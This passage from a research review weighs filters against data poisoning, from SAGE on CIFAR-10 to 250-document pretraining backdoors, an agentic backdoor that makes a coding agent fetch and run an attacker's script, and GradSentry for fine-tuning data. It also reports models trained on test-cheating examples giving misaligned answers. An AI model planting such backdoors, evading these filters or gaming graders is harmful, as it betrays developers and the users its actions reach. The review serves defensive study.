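A defender who can't recognise poison could try to get images that no attacker has touched, but the web is a poor source of them. Large collections such as LAION-400M list the addresses of images, and whoever controls an address can change what it returns. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which Han and colleagues cite, shows that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of such a collection by buying expired web domains.

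In a collection of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000 images. The image at a web address can change after an inspector approves it, so the approval is useful only if the defender keeps a copy of the approved file and trains on that copy.

With 0.01% of the images poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would be entirely clean 90% of the time. Sampling by class can be riskier, because the attacker decides what the replacement images show. If all 40,000 carry the same label, they could be a large share of that class, and a defender who draws 30 images per class would probably pick some of them.

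Taking one's own photographs avoids this problem. Qi and colleagues suggest it but don't say how much work it would take, and neither do the other papers on trusted sets. At one minute per photograph, the 300 references SCR needs for CIFAR-10 would take five hours, and the 30,000 for a dataset of 1,000 classes would take 500 hours. One minute is optimistic, because some subjects, such as frogs, have to be found first.

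Some kinds of trusted data can't be collected with a camera. Qi and colleagues also tested Confusion Training on Ember, a dataset that describes 600,000 program files for training malware detectors. To build a trusted set for that task, a defender would have to write malware or get it from someone else.

### SAGE: verify some of the poison too

SAGE uses 20 verified clean images and two verified poisoned ones for CIFAR-10, so it suits defenders who can inspect only a few images carefully. Han and colleagues value the poisoned images for showing where the attack is, since clean images show only what normal data looks like.

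An ordinary classifier trained on so few verified images would memorise them. SAGE therefore learns how to compare images by training on a different dataset, not on the verified images.

1. Draw four groups of 200 images from CIFAR-100, with two images from each of its 100 classes in every group.
2. Treat one group as references with known labels. Train a network to place images so that it can predict the labels of the other 600 from their similarity to the references. Let each group take a turn as the references, then draw new groups and repeat.
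3. Freeze the network, score every suspect image against the 22 verified ones, and remove those that score at least one half.

Let gⱼ be 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of suspect image i is

Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)),

where both sums run over the verified images. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is highest when they point in the same direction. The network learns the constant τ in step 2, and a larger τ gives the most similar images more of the vote. In a plain vote the poisoned examples would always lose, 20 to 2. To win, each one needs on average ten times the weight of a clean one.

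Training the network takes about half an hour, and it can then filter any number of datasets. Filtering 50,000 images takes four minutes.

#### Attacks on single inputs

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images for each of three clean-label attacks at each of three strengths. After filtering, two of the attacks never succeeded, and the third succeeded at most once in 20 attempts. Without a defence, the third had succeeded at least 75% of the time.

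SAGE removed between 769 and 995 images in these tests, and the published totals imply that 270 to 510 of them were clean. The comparison of ways to choose the verified images gives only about 200, although the attacks and the number of verified images appear to be the same. If the range of 270 to 510 is correct and most of the mistakes fell in the class that the attacker had poisoned, SAGE discarded between 6% and 11% of that class's clean images.

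For networks trained from scratch, accuracy dropped from about 95% to 90% after filtering. The removed images probably don't explain the whole drop, because deep k-NN removed fewer than 250 images in the same tests and accuracy fell just as much. Some difference in how the networks were trained may be responsible.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, but those rates come from only 20 attempts. Having two clean images per class would require 400 verified images for this dataset, so the work of certifying them grows with the number of classes.

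#### Backdoors

SAGE was less successful against four clean-label backdoors, each of which poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images. Before filtering, the attacks worked 90% to 94% of the time. After filtering, Narcissus still worked on 13% of the marked images, and three versions of Wicked Oddities worked on 27%, 34% and 46%. Wicked Oddities uses familiar triggers but carefully chooses which images to put them on.

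Other filters did even worse against Wicked Oddities. Activation clustering left the attack's success rate at around 90%, and both SPECTRE and Confusion Training left it above 55% in every version. FLARE reduced it to about 10% or less, but the retrained networks were only 46% to 55% accurate. Against Narcissus, activation clustering did best, leaving a success rate of 4%.

#### What the defender still has to trust

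If an attacker had poisoned CIFAR-100, SAGE's network might learn to place poisoned images beside clean ones, and the 22 verified images couldn't correct it. SAGE therefore relies on CIFAR-100 being clean, instead of the dataset it filters. This may be an improvement, because the attacker would have to tamper with both datasets, but Han and colleagues didn't test it.

The SAGE paper also acknowledges that the method was never tested with a poisoned image among the 20 supposedly clean ones. The formula suggests that SAGE could survive one such mistake. If a suspect image closely resembles every poisoned image and nothing else, the vote is two to one for removal when one poisoned image has been wrongly certified as clean. With two, the vote is tied, and the small weights of the genuinely clean images tip the decision towards keeping the suspect image.

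Finding two poisoned images may be the hardest part. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the dataset was poisoned. Inspectors who catch 14% of the poison, as in the study by Zeng and colleagues, would have to examine about 1,400 images to find two. They would also flag about 130 clean images and couldn't tell them from the poisoned ones. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert who examines each image much more closely, but in their experiments they already knew which images they had poisoned.

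An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that the two verified ones reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues consider this the most fundamental threat to SAGE, since it doesn't require the attacker to know which images the defender has verified. They expect it to make each poisoned image less effective, but they leave the experiment for future work.

### Experiments that would settle the question

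Measuring how much contamination each filter tolerates would take fairly little effort. For SCR, Confusion Training and SAGE, researchers could replace the trusted images with poisoned ones one at a time, measuring after each step how much poison the filter catches and how well the attack works after retraining. They should repeat the test with poisoned images designed to mislead that particular filter, since an attacker who expects the defender to draw trusted images from the dataset has good reason to plant some.

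To measure what people can certify, researchers would need to give inspectors full-size images, forensic tools and as much time as they wanted, and record how long each image took. The main result would be the share of poison in the set the inspectors approve. For image-only attacks, that share is currently 9.5% or more when a tenth of the source is poisoned. SCAn and Beatrix can apparently still identify the attacked class at that level, but nobody has published the corresponding figure for SAGE.

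## Do these filters work for language models trained on web data?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small images sorted into labelled classes, whereas large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Developers first pretrain these models on huge amounts of web text, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can poison the data at either stage, but a filter is much more likely to work on the fine-tuning data.

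### Text without classes

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCR compare an image with others that have the same label. Pretraining text has no such labels. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, so a document of 1,700 tokens contains about 1,700 prediction tasks. A defender could group documents by topic instead, but an attacker can spread the poison over many topics.

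It is also unclear which representation to examine, since each layer produces one vector per token. For a 1,700-token document, averaging a layer's vectors into one would dilute the effect of a trigger only a few tokens long. Keeping them all would give the filter 1,700 times as many vectors to search.

Most of the earlier filters require training one network on the suspect data and another on what is left. This takes little computation for CIFAR-10, but for a language model it doubles the computation spent on training, the largest expense. A smaller model could do the first pass. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (adjustable weights) times the amount of text, so a model with 600 million parameters could train on the whole training set of a 13-billion-parameter model with about 5% of the computation. This would help only if the small model learned the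 same backdoor.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers need very little text to poison a pretraining run. They worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. For the largest models, this was 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

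Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. This trained the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

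The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

In a second experiment, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This backdoor weakened slowly when training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

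### Looking for one document in 600,000

If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on about 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 was poisoned. Of the filters described earlier, SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison at the lowest poisoning rate. It found 30 of 31 poisoned images, and the 31 made up 0.06% of CIFAR-10. That rate is almost 400 times higher than in the language models' training data, and SPECTRE only had to search a single class.

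The separation condition for spectral signatures, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, is much harder to meet when the poisoned fraction ε is this small. With ε = 0.0000016 and σ = 1, the poisoned and clean means must be about 1,900 apart, compared with 11 when 5% of a class is poisoned. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so closer poison might still be detectable. If the representations were normally distributed, fewer than 250 clean documents would lie more than 4.7 standard deviations out in any one direction, so a defender who knew the right direction could easily find poison ten standard deviations away.

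The direction is hard to find because poison at that distance adds only 0.016% to the variance along it. Suppose each representation has 4,096 numbers and the defender has somehow whitened them perfectly, so that clean documents vary equally in every direction. Even then, with 155 million documents, chance alone would make the variance in some direction look about 1% larger than it really is, which would hide the poison's contribution.

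False positives also add up at this scale. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 2% of clean documents, which would be a good result on CIFAR-10. On a billion documents, it flags 20 million clean ones. If the attacker planted 250 poisoned documents, the filter flags about 80,000 clean documents for every poisoned one it catches. Checking every flagged document at one minute each would take around 170 people a full year.

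A developer could delete all 20 million flagged documents without reviewing them. Losing 2% of the data might do little harm, though the filter would probably remove unusual text, such as documents in rare languages. If an attacker planted only 250 documents, even a filter that caught 60% of them would leave just 100, which might be too few for the attack to work.

But an attacker can get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% of them by planting 25,000, which is 0.0025% of a billion documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of one public pretraining collection, roughly a hundred times that share. A filter therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't necessarily stop it.

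### Poison that reads like documentation

Four hundred random tokens in a row should be easy to catch with a simple check of text quality, without using learned representations. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used poison that is much harder to recognise, and a harmful behaviour. They aimed to make a command-line AI agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

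Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. One version of the poison imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command. The other, which usually worked better, stated the rule in ordinary prose. For example, a note about a routine software fix mentioned that a hook at a certain file path now runs the command. An AI model wrote these documents across 20 technical fields, each with 500 topics, and in 50 styles. Documents so varied might not form the tight cluster that many filters look for.

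All training after pretraining used clean data, but the finished 4-billion-parameter agent still ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained the trigger. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could come up in normal work. When the trigger was instead a rare string of punctuation marks, the success rate was 10.5%. The poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

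The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the corpus, or 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

These results also count against using a small model for the first pass. The smallest model ran the command on 13.1% of prompts with the file-path trigger, far fewer than the largest model did. A small model may learn the backdoor too weakly for its representations to reveal the poison, even if the full-size model learns it well.

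Every poisoned document contained the attacker's web address, so a defender who knew the address could find them all with a text search. Without the address, the defender would have to search for commands that download and run scripts, which also appear in many genuine installation guides.

Outlier filtering remains unproven for pretraining, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Researchers could test it directly using the poisoned text of Hu and colleagues. They would run a filter over the whole corpus, remove the most suspicious 2%, pretrain a new 4-billion-parameter model on the rest, and measure how often the finished agent runs the command. Training a second model after removing a random 2% would show whether any difference came from the filter or from the smaller dataset. Repeating the test with more poison would show how many more documents an attacker would have to plant to overcome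 the filter.

### Fine-tuning sets are small enough to check

In fine-tuning, too, an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

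The defender is in a much better position, though. A 2% false positive rate on 5,000 examples wrongly flags about 100, which one person can read in an afternoon. Retraining is also practical. And because the defender starts with a pretrained language model, filtering may not require training on the poison first.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the pretrained model to score each training example by its gradient, a large table of numbers describing the change the example would make to the model's last layer. That layer turns internal activations into a prediction of the next token.

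1. Compute the gradient for one example. To save time, keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the table's 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. They measure how strongly the change acts in each of its main directions.
3. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculate the normalised entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
4. Once every example has a score, plot a smoothed curve of how common each score is. If it has one peak at low scores and another at high scores, set the threshold at the lowest point between them. Otherwise use 0.7.
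5. Remove every example that scores above the threshold, then fine-tune on the rest.

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. Four equal directions give 0.5, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to about seven equal directions. Zhao and colleagues expect poison to score higher because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example.

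#### Recall, F1 and clean data

GradSentry was tested on four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of each poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words scattered through the input, and a rewrite of the input in the style of the Bible. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger (100% recall), and none of the attacks worked after filtering.

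F1 combines recall with precision, the share of removed examples that were poisoned. F1 was at least 97% on three of the datasets, where the filter discarded at most about 27 of 4,500 clean examples. On WebQA, a set of 3,401 web search questions, F1 was only 70% to 73%. With the rare-word trigger, for instance, the filter removed all 340 poisoned examples but also about 270 clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with CUBE, which clusters the examples' representations, and GraCeFul, which clusters their gradients. The table gives the range of results on the poisoned datasets and the average share of data each filter kept when nothing was poisoned.

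| Filter | What has to hold | Poison caught | Data kept when all of it is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Clean examples form the main cluster | 98–100% | 73% |
| GraCeFul | Clean examples form the main cluster | 89–100% | 79% |
| GradSentry | Poison produces more dispersed gradients, and the threshold suits the model | 100% | 97% |

The last column matters most to a defender who does not know whether there has been an attack. A clustering filter tends to flag a group of examples as suspicious even when none are poisoned. GraCeFul discarded no clean examples from WebQA with rare-word poison, but it discarded 48% of the dataset when there was no poison. GradSentry discarded 11% of the unpoisoned WebQA data and less than 1% of each of the other three sets.

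GradSentry also doesn't need most of the data to be clean, because it scores each example separately. It caught all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, while the clustering filters did badly once more than half of the data was poisoned.

#### What GradSentry trusts

GradSentry needs no trusted examples, but it relies on the pretrained model. If the model had already learned the attacker's response from poisoned pretraining data, fine-tuning examples that repeat it would change the model less, and their gradients might resemble those of clean examples.

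The threshold is another weak point. Clean data normally has only one peak, so the filter uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues chose that value from experiments in which they knew which examples were poisoned. In tests on other language models, the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80. A defender with an unfamiliar model might still need a trusted set of clean examples to choose the right value.

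The perfect recall may also depend on how the attacks were built. Every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link for more information. According to a formula in the paper, the gradient is a sum of one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. If the training loss covers only the answer's tokens, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can't score above 0.25. The attacker's ending adds around ten tokens. Clean answers in such question sets tend to be short, so GradSentry may partly be measuring answer length.

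Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against an attacker who knows the method. The attacker added relevant material to the question and blended the correct answer with the malicious one, to make the gradient resemble a clean example's. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the malicious ending was the same as before. An attack that changes a single word, such as "yes" to "no", would be a harder test.

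Long clean answers could cause the opposite mistake, since they too can push the model in many directions. This would be a serious problem for pretraining documents, which are far longer than answers to quiz questions. Computation is less of an obstacle. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, a billion examples would take between 5,600 and 13,900 hours on one processor, although longer documents would take more time.

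### Odd words and image captions

Another defence, ONION, looks for the trigger itself by deleting words that make a sentence harder for a language model to predict, so it depends on how well that model predicts normal text. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks still worked more than 90% of the time in 10 of 16 cases. ONION was nearly useless against the Bible-style trigger, which has no single odd word to delete. GradSentry may have done better because it looks at the effect of the answer, without having to recognise the trigger.

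Models such as CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions, which also have no classes. The nearest-neighbour scores from the 2025 study of CLIP-style training need neither classes nor a trusted set, but they work only if poison is rare enough that a poisoned example's nearest neighbours are not all poisoned too.

Research on attacks against models that combine text with images has focused on models that are already trained. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) compares in detail 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, only 11 of which concern attacks on training.

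### When clean data makes poison work

Filters that judge a dataset on its own may miss poison that becomes harmful only in combination with other data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, similar to a model without this fine-tuning.

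When Clarke and colleagues mixed the same kind of examples with four times as many clean ones that had an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 16% under the special instruction and did not change under the ordinary one. They explain that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned data, so it contains no evidence linking the bad behaviour to the trigger in particular. Clean examples of the task without the trigger provide that evidence.

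These were small models and datasets that the researchers had built for the purpose. But a developer who buys fine-tuning data from two suppliers could test each set separately, find nothing wrong, and create a backdoor by combining them. It is safer to filter and test the mixture that the model will train on.

Filtering by content has a further limit. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) notes that this can happen even after developers remove every document that obviously shows the trait.

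### Checking where the data came from

If a filter can't guarantee that the data is clean, a developer can at least check where it came from. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious code. Many companies download both from public sites.

A provenance check records who supplied a file and stores a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This prevents an attacker from replacing a dataset after somebody has approved it, which is a danger with images and pages fetched from the web. The check doesn't show that the data was clean when the supplier released it.

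A digital signature has the same weakness if an attacker takes over the supplier's account. In June 2026, attackers used hijacked publishing credentials to release 32 poisoned software packages, according to *AI Security Incident Case* by the security company NSFOCUS. The packages carried signatures from SLSA, a system meant to show that software has come through its proper build process. These were programs, not training data, but a signed dataset could fail in the same way.

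A developer can use provenance records to set the upper limit on the poisoning rate that several filters need, and to choose examples from trusted contributors as the clean reference set. This helps less with pretraining, because so much of the web comes from people the developer knows nothing about.

A company that downloads a trained model often can't see its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this inherently difficult, because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

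### A harder test for fine-tuning filters

GradSentry is already fast enough to be worth running on fine-tuning data. It took less than four minutes on each dataset and discarded little clean data from most of them. But the evidence that it works covers only one kind of malicious answer, so a dataset that passes may still be poisoned.

The attack by Souly and colleagues on safety training would make a better test. Its clean examples are harmful requests followed by refusals, and its poisoned examples are harmful requests with a trigger, followed by harmful answers. Researchers could write the refusals and the harmful answers at the same length, so that the filter can't separate them by length. They should start with 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 and choose the threshold without knowing which examples are poisoned. Running the filter on clean datasets with long answers would show how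 much clean data it discards.

The same experiment could measure the value of trusted data. One group of defenders would use the automatic threshold, and another would set the threshold using a few hundred examples written by people they know. If the second group caught much more poisoned data while discarding the same amount of clean data, developers would have good reason to pay for those examples.
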